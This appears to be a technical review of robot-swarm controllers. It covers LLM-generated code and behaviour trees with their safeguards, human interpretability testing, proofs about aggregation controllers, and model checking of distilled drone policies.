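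Ji and colleagues ran GenSwarm's whole process 100 times for each of ten tasks, including flocking, exploration and forming a line, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the language model. The simulated robots met the success criteria in 81% of the 1,000 trials. In a six-task comparison that used GPT-4o instead, GenSwarm succeeded in 74% of trials. Code-as-Policy, a method for writing robot programs, succeeded in 40%, and MetaGPT, a general system for writing software, in 31%. The comparison favoured Code-as-Policy and MetaGPT because it left out their programs that crashed. Both o1-mini and GPT-4o date from 2024, so current models may do better.

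The video check made little difference. Without it, GenSwarm succeeded in 71% of trials, three points lower than with it. With 600 trials per version, that gap could easily be chance. About a quarter of the final programs failed even with the check. The results don't show whether the video model missed these failures or noticed them but the revisions didn't fix them. Ji and colleagues also don't report how many errors the earlier checks caught.

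The model wrote the code without the success criteria, so it could not tailor its programs to them. But the criteria are looser than the instructions. The circle criterion measures only how far the robots are from the right radius, so robots bunched together on one side would pass. The aggregation criterion requires only that every robot be within one metre of its nearest neighbour, so pairs scattered across the arena would pass. Collisions, which the aggregation instruction forbids, do not affect the result. Some of the 81% counted as successful might therefore not satisfy the person who gave the instruction. Detailed instructions sometimes failed, but less often than vague ones.

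### CommandSwarm: from a command to a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree restricts the model more than Python does, because software can check every action in the tree against a list of allowed actions. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses this check when turning spoken or written commands into trees for a simulated swarm. One test command is for the robots to detect a target and freeze once they reach it.

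A translation model first puts the command into English. A safety filter, itself a language model, rejects commands that are dangerous or unrelated to the swarm's work. The system then gives the main language model the command, the permitted actions and conditions, and the required format. A conventional program called a parser checks the resulting tree. It rejects answers that contain anything besides a tree, are badly formatted, lack required parts or use an action that isn't permitted. Trees that pass these checks go to the simulator.

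Majeed and Majid compared eleven freely available models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on five commands, then tested the best three on 50 new examples. They chose Falcon3-Instruct-10B and trained it further on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. The table shows the share of its trees that the parser accepted.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Before further training | After further training |
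|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

Even after training, the parser stopped 14 of the 50 trees that the model wrote without a worked example. Majeed and Majid don't break these down by type of error. They also did not measure whether the accepted trees carried out the commands. With invented action names, a faulty tree for the freezing task could look like this:

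```
Fallback
├─ Sequence: target detected?, FREEZE
└─ WANDER
```

A robot running this tree freezes as soon as it detects the target, which may be at the other end of the arena. The tree needs an APPROACH action before FREEZE, but the parser would accept the tree without one. Majeed and Majid also scored how closely the text of each tree matched a reference tree. The error would barely lower this score, since most of the text is correct.

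The safety filter was not tested separately, so its error rate is unknown. It also runs after translation. If the translation model turns "stay away from the door" into "stay at the door", the filter and the parser receive the wrong command, and nothing in it would make either of them reject it. The system can log the English text with each tree, but to catch the error, an operator would have to read it before the robots move.

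### Valid trees that do the wrong thing

*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) measured both whether a tree was valid and whether it worked, though only for single robots. The robot's software provides a contract that lists the available actions, the settings each one accepts and the permitted node types. The contract can also include templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn. The language model reads the contract and submits a tree. If the tree breaks the contract, the software rejects it and returns the reasons, and the model may try again up to five times.

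The table shows the results for 60 simulated tasks that involved finding, fetching and placing objects.

| Model | Templates | Valid at first attempt | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | no | 85% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 90% | 83% |

Another 50 tasks varied the wording of the requests. Across all 110 tasks, Gemma without templates failed 55 times, and the check stopped only five of these failures. In 37 others, the robot reported an error while running the tree, for instance when it tried to pick up an object with its gripper already full. The remaining 13 failures are the most dangerous because the tree ran to the end without raising any error, even though the task was not done.

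Salfity and colleagues also gave each model ten requests that the robot could not fulfil, and the models refused only 50–70% of them. When asked to call a lift, for example, a model wrote a valid tree that drove the robot to the lift and made it wait. The check accepted this tree, so an operator who relied on the check alone would wrongly expect the lift to come.

### New code during a mission

*Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich, 2025) describes a swarm that can request new code without human involvement. The robots organise themselves into a temporary hierarchy with one leader, which receives information from the others. Their mission is to move forward in a square formation, but their program has no rule for avoiding obstacles. If the swarm is stuck for too long, the leader sends a description of the robots, the mission and the detected obstacles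 to the language model DeepSeek R1 and asks it to improve the code. The leader installs whatever code the model returns and passes it on, and each robot that receives it does the same.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this once with six real robots and two obstacles, then ran 20 simulations with 34 robots and 15 obstacles. In 17 of the simulations, all the robots got past the obstacles. In the other three, the new code left out the check that allowed the leader to detect stuck robots, and some robots were left behind while the rest completed the mission. The same check triggers the request for help, so without it the swarm had no way to get the error corrected.

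A reader could easily have missed the omission. The new code contains the obstacle avoidance that the swarm needed, and nothing in it looks wrong. A comparison with the old program makes the loss visible, as in this simplified sketch, where a minus marks a deleted line and a plus marks a new one:

```
  move forward in formation
- if robots are stuck, start counting
- if the count passes the limit, ask for new code
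+ if an obstacle is close, steer away from it
```

The reader would still have to realise that the deleted lines matter. There was probably time for a review, since the robots were already stuck and a few more minutes would only have delayed them, but the system had no step for one. As the paper outlines it, the request to the model also lacked an instruction to keep the check. Zhu and colleagues suggest separating code that can change from code that must stay the same. If the check is in the fixed part, generated code cannot remove it, so nobody has to watch for its deletion.

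*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) generates new code only when an operator asks for it. The operator shows a hand gesture to a camera and describes what the robots should do in response. A language model then builds or changes a state machine, including the code that runs when a robot enters, stays in or leaves a state. Software checks that the code compiles and returns faulty code to the model. The operator can watch the result in a simulator and request changes before using the gesture to control the robots.

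In 270 trials with three language models, the generated state machines moved simulated robots nearly the same way as handmade ones 91.4% of the time. Requests for new formation shapes were the hardest, and only about 69% of these succeeded when the description was not highly detailed. Three operators also steered 50 simulated robots by gesture and completed all 18 of their test runs.

In another demonstration, an operator stopped the simulated robots midway through a task and asked for two new gestures, one to stretch the formation vertically and the other horizontally. The update took 62 seconds. The operator then watched the robots and noticed that both gestures did the same thing. The correction changed one line and took 25 seconds.

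The operator found this error without reading any code. Nazzari and colleagues instruct the model never to ask users for feedback on the code, since the system is meant for people without training. Operators can catch errors this way if they are visible immediately, but a missing rule for stuck robots would stay hidden until a robot got stuck, perhaps out of the operator's sight. The state machines are also harder to read than they look in diagrams, because several run at the same time and one gesture can switch more than one of them.

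### Five checks before deployment

Strobel and colleagues propose checking the syntax of generated code first and then the collective behaviour it produces. This proposal and the safeguards in the systems above suggest five checks for a controller written by a language model. Quick automatic checks come first, so that people spend time only on code that runs. The table uses the carrying team from the first section as its example.

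| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | a missing bracket | robots drop items on grey floor |
| Allowed actions | an invented action, RECHARGE | PICK UP and DROP are swapped |
| Simulation | robots jam at the depot in most runs | robots jam in one run out of 100 |
| Human review | no rule for an item that slips from the gripper | a jam that arises only when 20 robots interact |
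| Limited trial | the gripper loses items when a real robot turns | crowding that needs more robots than the trial has |

A syntax check guarantees very little. In Lua, which both Zhu's and Nazzari's teams use, code with a misspelt variable normally still compiles, and the variable has no value. The mistake may not cause an error until a robot runs that line. Nazzari and colleagues' system sends such errors back to the model for repair, but only after the code has started running.

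A list of allowed actions works well for behaviour trees, where every action has a name. General code can combine permitted functions in countless ways, so the functions themselves need limits, such as GenSwarm's speed cap.

Simulation is the first check that can show what the team does. A controller that fails in 1% of runs still has a 37% chance of passing 100 runs in a row. The test must also measure everything the instruction asks for, including equal spacing and the absence of collisions. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) automates the repair of a single robot's controller. One language model writes the controller, and another uses the test results to improve the first one's instructions, for up to 20 rounds. After that many rounds, the controller may have adapted to those tests, so an engineer should hold back some starting positions for a final test.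 Model checking can cover every case in a formal model, while simulation covers only a sample of runs.

The human reviewer should compare the code with the original instruction, in case it does only part of the task, such as driving to the lift, and with the previous version, in case a safety check has disappeared. Language models often add a description of their code, but the reviewer has to read the code itself because that is all the robots run. Strobel and colleagues also warn of security flaws that could let an attacker take control of the swarm. Such a flaw may not affect the mission, so it may never show up in a normal simulation.

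It is unknown how many errors reviewers would catch. Ji and colleagues call their code interpretable but did not test this with readers, and Salfity and colleagues leave human inspection of the trees to future work.

The limited trial uses a few real robots at low speed in a closed-off area. It tests what the simulator may get wrong, such as slipping wheels and noisy sensors. But in a trial with four carrying robots, no robot can have more than three neighbours, so SPREAD OUT never runs. The engineer should add robots in stages and watch for rules that run for the first time.

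### When controllers change every few minutes

Language models can write controllers faster than people can review them. Salfity and colleagues' system took 50 to 70 seconds to write each tree with Sonnet, and 5 to 10 seconds in early tests where the model already had the contract. Suppose a new controller arrives every five minutes and a careful review takes ten. After an hour, twelve have arrived and the reviewer has finished six, so the robots must either wait or run code that nobody has read.

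Strobel and colleagues go further, writing that changing controllers during deployment rules out direct human verification. The claim is too strong for robots that can safely stop and wait, like Zhu's stuck swarm or the simulated robots that Nazzari's operator halted. It applies to missions where waiting is dangerous, such as a search for injured people.

As a compromise, they suggest preparing a template before the mission and letting the model change only a few settings. For example, if the model may change only the crowding threshold in the carrying team's decision tree, there are only 20 possible controllers. An engineer can review and simulate all of them beforehand, and the robots can switch between them as often as necessary. However, the swarm cannot gain a new ability this way, such as the obstacle avoidance that Zhu's robots lacked.

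For larger changes, a reviewer can save time by reading only the lines that differ from the last approved version. But a small edit can have a large effect. In Ligot and colleagues' foraging tree, lowering one probability from 1 to 0.95 spoiled the search. The simulation tests therefore have to run again after every change, even to a single line.

Frequent updates can also leave a team running mixed versions, because when code spreads from robot to robot, some robots run the new version while the rest run the old one. Two versions that each work well alone may conflict, for instance if robots keep right in one and left in the other, and reviewing each version separately cannot solve this problem. The robots should either stand still until all of them have the new version or switch at an agreed time. Each robot should also record which version it is running and since when, so that an investigator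 can read the code that was active when something went wrong.

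## Checking whether people can follow the controller

A controller can be a decision tree and still be hard for people to follow. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. A tree may also be clear to the engineer who chose its observations but confusing to a new operator. The most direct check is to give people the controller and test how well they can follow it.

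### Four tests for a reader

The table lists four ways to test whether people can follow the carrying team's decision tree from the first section, from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Test | Task for the reader | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | A robot is carrying nothing on grey floor and has five neighbours. What does it do? | SPREAD OUT |
| Say what would change it | What is the smallest drop in the neighbour count that would make it search? | two fewer neighbours |
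| Find a planted fault | Someone has altered the tree. What is wrong? | see below |
| Correct it | Edit the tree so that the team works properly again. | a repair that breaks nothing else |

For the third test, an examiner could swap two conditions in the half of the tree for robots that carry nothing:

```
more than 3 neighbours?
├─ yes: SPREAD OUT
└─ no:  floor black?
        ├─ yes: PICK UP
        └─ no:  SEARCH
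```

Every line still looks reasonable, but robots crowd together at the depot, so one that arrives at a busy time now leaves without an item. A reader can correctly predict every action of this faulty tree without noticing the fault, because prediction only requires following the branches. Finding the fault requires knowing the team's task and imagining several robots at the depot at once. Correcting it also requires foreseeing how the edit will change behavior elsewhere. A simulator can score the edited tree.

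The examiner has to allow for guessing. If a controller has only two actions, about 19% of people who guess at random will get at least four out of five predictions right. If SEARCH is the correct answer to most of the questions, a reader who always answers SEARCH will do well, so the questions should cover every leaf. A test with planted faults needs some controllers without faults, since a reader who reports a fault every time would otherwise get full marks.

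### What readers have done in studies

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three controllers for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a neural network, and a rule list, which is a tree where every "yes" leads straight to an action. For each controller, the participants traced five situations through it to predict the action, then rated how usable and interpretable it was. The researchers also timed them.

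Participants rated the tree and the list clearly higher than the network and finished sooner with them. The network had been simplified to binary weights and no activation functions to keep the arithmetic manageable. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it, so the real gap is probably larger than the measured one. However, the paper's main text does not report how many predictions were correct. The ratings and times show that people found the tree easier and quicker to use, but not that they understood it.

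In Paleja, Chen and colleagues' user study of their driving trees, people also rated the trees easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks.

Robot programmers more often encounter behaviour trees and state machines. *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for comprehension and usability. Dragule (2026) describes a controlled experiment with Groot, a graphical tool for behaviour trees, and FlexBE, a tool for state machines. Both tools ranked above average in comprehension, so neither format is inherently unreadable.

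*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the correction test. In the study, 60 people had 15 minutes per task to program a simulated mobile robot arm, for instance to stack cubes or lay a table. A good solution typically had about 15 nodes. Depending on the version of the interface, an assistant suggested trees using a language model, a planner and two optimisation methods. Participants could edit these trees and run them in a simulator that coloured each node by whether it had succeeded, had failed or was still running.

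People with the full assistant did better than both people without one and the assistant alone, so they evidently improved some of the machine-made trees. They may have done so partly by trial and error, since the simulator let them test an edit without understanding why it helped. To measure understanding, an examiner could ask people to write down their correction before they open the simulator. Styrud and colleagues also excluded all random events from the tasks, because early trials suggested that users could not build trees to handle them in the time available. Robots in a swarm face such events constantly as their neighbours come and go.

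Neither Silva nor Styrud asked participants to find a planted fault, though that test most resembles reviewing a controller written by a language model.

### Preference and team performance

People who work alongside a robot may never see its controller. They judge the robot by what it does, and their judgement can differ from the team's score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) measured both the score and people's judgement in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Two players build five coloured piles in ascending order, for up to 25 points. Each player sees only the partner's cards, and they can communicate only through a few kinds of hint, so a player has to work out why the partner gave a particular hint.

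Each of the 29 participants played three games with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules, and three with Other-Play, a neural policy trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Nobody told them which was which. Scores did not differ significantly between the two, but participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and found it more reliable and easier to understand. Experienced players were especially negative about Other-Play, while novices rated the two about the same.

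Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and over three games they scored more with it than with SmartBot (57 points against 28, 68 against 48, and 70 against 35). All three still chose the strongest preference for SmartBot. A designer would need to look at both scores and preferences to notice this mismatch, and might have rejected the partner these three people did best with by relying on preferences alone.

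The participants never saw SmartBot's rules, so the study does not show that readable rules make a controller a better teammate. SmartBot uses conventions common among human players, which may have made its moves easier to interpret. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 241 people each played with two of eight partners. Participants gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to neural policies trained with Off-Belief learning, which discourages private conventions. People can therefore prefer a neural partner to one with handwritten rules.

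The game score was again only weakly related to how people felt about the teamwork. Excluding a partner that moved at random, the correlation between score and teamwork rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Visible mistakes may matter more. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses made after a partner played a card were for a card the partner should have known was unplayable.

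Evaluations of robot teams should separately measure the team's score, people's willingness to work with the robots, and people's ability to follow the controller, because a high value for one does not guarantee high values for the others. This also applies when operators supervise a swarm from a distance.

### Measures that need no participants

When an optimiser tries thousands of controllers, researchers cannot test each one on people. They use simple measures instead, most often the number of leaves in a tree, its depth or the number of different observations it uses. The carrying tree has five leaves, a depth of three and three different observations.

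Kohler and colleagues propose two measures that also apply to other formats. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the memory the program takes up as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. A tree can take up a lot of memory and still choose actions quickly, because each decision follows only one path.

To compare formats fairly, they translate every controller into plain Python with each operation written out in order. Otherwise, optimised software libraries make controllers of the same type but very different sizes look about equally simple.

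They then distilled trained networks into roughly 40,000 simpler policies, including ordinary trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums, linear formulas and small networks. Which format was simpler depended on the measure. Trees were simpler than networks when judged by time, but a network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by memory.

Simpler controllers did not always earn less reward. In a spacecraft-landing task, controllers could be simplified up to a point without scoring lower. In the video game Pong, only policies above a certain level of simplicity reached the target score. No format balanced simplicity and reward best in every task. A small network was best for the landing and a tree was best for Pong. In Seaquest, a game with 180 input numbers, none of the simplified policies reached the target score. The number of inputs was the best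 predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. They did not test readers on the policies themselves, and both measures can mislead. One of the policies they print drives a car out of a valley by computing three numbers and choosing the action with the largest:

```
push left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575
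coast      = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × speed − 0.630
push right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × speed + 0.054
```

At position −0.5 and speed 0.01, the results are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. The program is short and fast, and anyone with a calculator can predict its next action. But if someone changed the minus before 30.830 to a plus, few readers would spot it, and the program's size and running time would stay the same.

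An average can hide long decision paths. If a robot reaches its action after one test in 95% of steps and after twelve in the other 5%, the average is 1.55 tests. An investigator may have to read the twelve-test path after an accident.

A small count also doesn't mean that a controller is easy to interpret, since even Francesca and colleagues' two-state machine requires some arithmetic. Conversely, dead branches make a simple controller look complicated. These measures are useful for discarding hopeless candidates, but an engineer should test the rest on readers.

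### How quickly a tree outgrows its reader

Each additional level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* leaves. A full tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves and one of depth 15 has 32,768. If checking one leaf takes ten seconds, checking every leaf takes under three minutes for the smaller tree and 91 hours for the larger. A person might pass the prediction test on the larger tree, because each prediction follows only one path, yet have no realistic chance of finding a planted fault.

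Trees rarely have as many tests as their depth allows. The depth-15 drone trees from the first section have about 1,800 tests each, about 5% of the maximum, but checking every leaf of one would still take five hours.

Ringer and Tokic measured how the score changes as a tree shrinks. They first distilled neural policies for single agents into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows some of the average scores, where higher is better.

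| Task | Neural teacher | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Car in a valley | −101 | −102 |
| Spacecraft landing, engines on or off | 149 | 233 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The tree for the running robot lost 44% of the teacher's score and was still far too large to read in full. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the loss. If so, a tree that matched the teacher would be even larger. In the first two tasks, the trees lost almost nothing. In the landing task, they did better than a teacher that performed poorly, perhaps because the teacher had overfitted.

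Their most successful pruning method, which they call decision-tree adaptive constrained pruning, then works as follows:

1. Run the tree and count how often the agent passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward.
4. Keep the change if the reward is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
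5. Repeat until no further node can go.

The minimum reward for each step is

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

R_prev is the reward after the previous step, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200 points and the designer allows drops of 10 with a floor of 160. The first cut must leave at least 190 points. If it leaves 191, the next must leave at least 181, and no series of cuts can take the reward below 160. If a cut raises the reward to 230, Γ caps the next minimum at 190.

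The trade-off between size and score can be uneven, as it was in a version of the landing task with continuously adjustable engines. The teacher scored 262, and a successful landing requires a score of 200.

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 |
| 126 | 164 |
| 117 | 149 |
| 33 | 194 |
| 32 | 206 |
| 31 | 168 |
| 29 | 185 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, and a person could check it in just over five minutes. It was also the only small tree to score above 200. Part of its lead may be luck, though, because trees that differ by a single leaf scored 194 and 168, and results varied widely within each test. The designer should run it again from new starting positions before relying on it.

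Pruning by visits can also remove branches that the robots need, without the reward check detecting it. Suppose the carrying robots have a branch that sends them to a charger when the battery is low, but every test run ends before a battery gets low. No robot uses the branch, so it is among the first to be pruned, and the reward stays the same. In longer runs, the robots then run out of power in the middle of the floor. Test runs should include such emergencies, or the designer should exempt these branches from pruning.

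### What the tests in a tree refer to

Ringer and Tokic warn that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if the larger tree's attributes are clear. In an invented example of this, robots have to pass through a narrow doorway. The first controller uses raw coordinates, where x is the robot's own position along the room and y₂ is robot 2's position across it.

```
x > 3.1?
├─ yes: y₂ > 0.8?
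│       ├─ yes: WAIT
│       └─ no:  GO
└─ no:  GO
```

The second controller uses distances and whether the robot is carrying an item:

```
doorway closer than 1 m?
├─ yes: nearest robot closer than 0.5 m?
│       ├─ yes: carrying?
│       │       ├─ yes: GO
│       │       └─ no:  WAIT
│       └─ no:  GO
└─ no:  GO
```

The first tree is simpler by all three counts, with fewer leaves, less depth and fewer observations. But a reader needs a floor plan to find out what happens at 3.1, and has to notice that the rule doesn't account for any robot except robot 2. The second tree's purpose is clear from its tests. A reader can also find its fault without a map. When two robots meet at the doorway, both will wait if neither is carrying anything, and both will go if both are carrying something.

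Silva and colleagues tested readable trees in a simulation where two drones follow two spreading wildfires. Both drones run the same controller and cannot communicate. Each receives its distances to the centres of the fires and is told which fire is closer. The best readable tree scored −36 and the best neural policy −87, where zero is perfect. The tree checks the distances to the north and west and never sends a drone south or east. This suits the simulation, where fires always spread from the south-east to the north-west. A firefighter can see from the tree, but not from the score, that the drones could not follow a fire moving the other way.

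Clear observations move some of the complexity into the code that computes them. "Distance to nearest robot" may cover only robots within sensor range, and the software must return a value when there are none, such as the kilobots' default of 500 mm. Readers therefore need both the tree and a definition of each observation that gives its units, range and value when the sensor detects nothing.

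## Predicting and verifying what the group will do

A person can understand every line of a controller and still fail to foresee what a group of robots running it will do. In the carrying team's decision tree, a robot that carries nothing and has more than three neighbours moves away from them. This rule can block the nest. Suppose the nest is an alcove with a single entrance. A robot drives in and drops its item while more than three loaded robots crowd in behind it, so it moves away from them, towards the back wall. Later robots do the same until the alcove is full of unloaded robots, which cannot leave because they keep moving away from the crowd at the entrance. The loaded robots cannot get in, and deliveries stop even though every robot follows its rule correctly.

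In an open nest, the same rule would clear the floor as intended. The outcome depends on the shape of the nest, the number of robots and when they arrive, none of which appear in the tree. The reader has only five leaves to check, but if each of the 20 robots can be on any of 100 floor cells, with or without an item, the team can be in about 10^46 situations.

### One bit in, two wheel speeds out

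Garzón Ramos and Hauert call the search for rules that produce a particular group behaviour a puzzle. They name gathering in one place, or aggregation, as one of the puzzles that first drew attention to swarm robotics. Gauci, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, tackled it in 2014 with an extremely simple controller. Their e-pucks have no memory and use one sensor, which detects whether another robot is straight ahead. The controller turns this single bit into speeds for the two wheels, as fractions of full speed:

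```
robot straight ahead?
├─ yes: left 1, right −1      (turn clockwise on the spot)
└─ no:  left −0.7, right −1   (reverse clockwise in a circle)
```

Anyone can predict this controller's next action, but few people would guess that it gathers robots into a cluster. Gauci and colleagues found it by simulating all 194,481 combinations of four wheel speeds in steps of 0.1, each 100 times with ten robots, and keeping the best. Driving straight towards any visible robot, which a person might try first, worked less well.

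The geometry is easiest to follow when one robot moves and the other stands still. The moving robot reverses around a circle with a radius of 14.45 cm, taking about eight seconds per loop. When its sensor points at the other robot, it turns on the spot until it no longer detects it. This turn shifts the centre of its next circle towards the other robot. If *d* is the distance from the centre of the circle to the stationary robot, *R* the radius of the circle and *r* the radius of the stationary robot, then after each loop

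d_new = √(d² − 4Rr)

An e-puck has a radius of 3.7 cm, so a distance of 50 cm shrinks to 47.8 cm after the first loop. Within ten loops, the circle reaches the other robot and the two robots touch.

Gauci and colleagues proved that a moving robot always reaches a stationary one, and published a similar proof for two moving robots. For larger groups, they had only experimental observations. In simulation, groups of 100 to 1,000 robots formed a single cluster in every run. In 27 of 30 trials with 40 real e-pucks, all the robots were in one cluster after 15 minutes. In two of the other trials, one robot remained outside the cluster, and in the third, the robots ended in separate clusters of 25 and 15. The proofs also assume a sensor with unlimited range. Gauci and colleagues showed that no controller of this kind can guarantee aggregation with a limited range, and the real sensors worked reliably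 only up to about 150 cm in an arena four metres long.

*Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (Daymude, Harasha and colleagues, 2021) showed that every group of more than three robots has starting positions from which it never gathers. If the robots start in back-to-back pairs, with no robot in front of any other, each robot tries to reverse but its partner blocks it, so the pairs stay apart forever. With an odd number of robots, the arrangement also needs one blocked trio.

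Steinberg and Solovey (2025) found in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* that the proof for two moving robots also has a gap. The proof treats the robots as gathered once their circles are close enough for a collision, but two robots can drive backward around the same circle on opposite sides without ever detecting each other. The controller failed to bring the two robots together in 4.24% of 10,000 simulated random starts.

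Steinberg and Solovey give a different controller and prove that it brings two robots together. Each robot turns on the spot until another is straight ahead, then drives forward. Once the two robots face each other, they stay in each other's view until they touch. The same controller can fail with four robots if they start as two separate pairs, nose to nose, because each robot detects only its partner and pushes against it forever. Steinberg and Solovey also prove that every one-bit controller, whatever its four wheel speeds, fails for some group size and some starting positions. With Gauci's controller, an even-sized group of four or more robots placed at random in a large enough area has a positive chance of starting in such a position.

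These proofs assume perfect sensors and wheels that never slip. According to Daymude and colleagues, real e-pucks escape the back-to-back deadlock because slipping and collisions push them past one another. In their simulations, the controller tolerated wrong sensor readings in up to 5% of steps, but at higher error rates the robots increasingly failed to aggregate. But noise does not free the robots from every trap. Steinberg and Solovey simulated a ring of robots around a single robot, using a version of Gauci's controller with a tighter circle. Some runs failed at every level of noise and slippage they tried.

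Although the controller has only one test and two actions, researchers took seven years to publish the deadlock and about ten to publish the gap in the two-robot proof. An engineer could still reasonably use it based on the good results of trials with 40 real robots, rather than on a theorem about that many robots.

### Checking drones in pairs

Model checking answers a narrower question than these proofs, covering one team size in one model of the world. Farooq and Iqbal used it on simulated teams of three, five and seven drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. The drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell. It detects targets up to two cells away and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within eight cells. Neural policies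 control the drones, and the verification has four stages:

1. Describe each situation with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the number of drones within radio range and the share of received messages that are identical.
2. Distil each drone's policy into a decision tree, using 100,000 recorded decisions.
3. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance.
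4. Have PRISM compute the probability of a collision for each pair of drones, and add up the results.

The choice of features strongly affects how closely the trees copy the original policy. With only the 14 numbers that a drone normally observes, the trees for five drones had a fidelity of 78.2%. Adding features for positions and distances raised it to 89.4%, features for messages to 94.7%, and features for task progress to 97.9%.

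PRISM needs a finite list of states and the probability of moving from each state to the next. The translation therefore replaces every test with one on whole numbers, so that "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The model's randomness comes from the drones' starting positions and from the leaves of the trees. If 94% of the held-back examples that reach a leaf match its action, the modelled drone takes that action with 94% probability and otherwise takes a random other action. This is meant to account for cases where the tree and the network differ.

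A joint model of five drones would have too many states, so each model follows two drones in detail. Random stand-ins replace the others. Farooq and Iqbal estimated how these stand-ins move from 1,000 additional simulated episodes, depending on the region of the grid, the number of neighbours and the distance to them. They then use the union bound, a rule of probability that holds even if the events are related:

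P(any collision) ≤ sum of P(collision) over all pairs

For three drones, a joint model was still feasible. It gave a collision probability of 0.10%, and the sum over pairs gave 0.12%, so the sum exaggerated only slightly. The whole check ran on a desktop computer:

| Drones | Pairs | Run time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 10 | 52 minutes | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 21 | 3 hours 46 minutes | 12.4 GB |

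An engineer could therefore recheck five drones after every change to their controllers, and seven drones overnight.

The way the drones communicate also affects how easy they are to verify. Farooq and Iqbal repeated the procedure with two other kinds of neural policy, which use lists of continuous numbers as messages. These teams completed nearly as many missions (70–72%, compared with 74%), but their trees reached a fidelity of only about 85%, and the check took around three hours for five drones. Choosing a fixed set of messages before training could save a lot of work later, at least with this type of model checker.

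The five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. The table gives the main results for a 200-step episode. The last column comes from simulating the original neural policies.

| Event | Required | Trees, computed by PRISM | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
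| Drones always keep the minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team deadlocks | at most 2% | 0.8% | not reported |
| All drones stay connected by radio | at least 90% | 94.3% | not reported |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
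| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | not reported |

A collision probability of 0.3% meets the limit but still means about one collision in 333 missions, or roughly one a month for a team that flies ten missions a day.

### From the trees back to the networks

PRISM's 0.3% describes the trees, while the drones in the study run neural networks. To connect the two, Farooq and Iqbal prove an upper bound:

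p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε

H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the share of decisions in which the tree and network differ. The bound assumes that every such difference could cause a collision. At 97.9% fidelity, it gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To keep the result below 1%, the tree and network could differ in only about one in 28,600 decisions, even when only one drone's decisions are counted.

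Farooq and Iqbal rely on the 10,000 simulated episodes behind the last column of the table instead of the bound. The collision rates differ by 0.1 percentage points and the other safety figures by at most 0.6. The model of the trees gives the worse result in all six comparisons, so its estimates are conservative here. Farooq and Iqbal also examined where the trees and networks disagree. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, which helps explain why they rarely affected collisions. In contrast, 68% occurred where a drone had at least three others within radio range, and the results for coordination and for capturing all targets differ more, by about four points.

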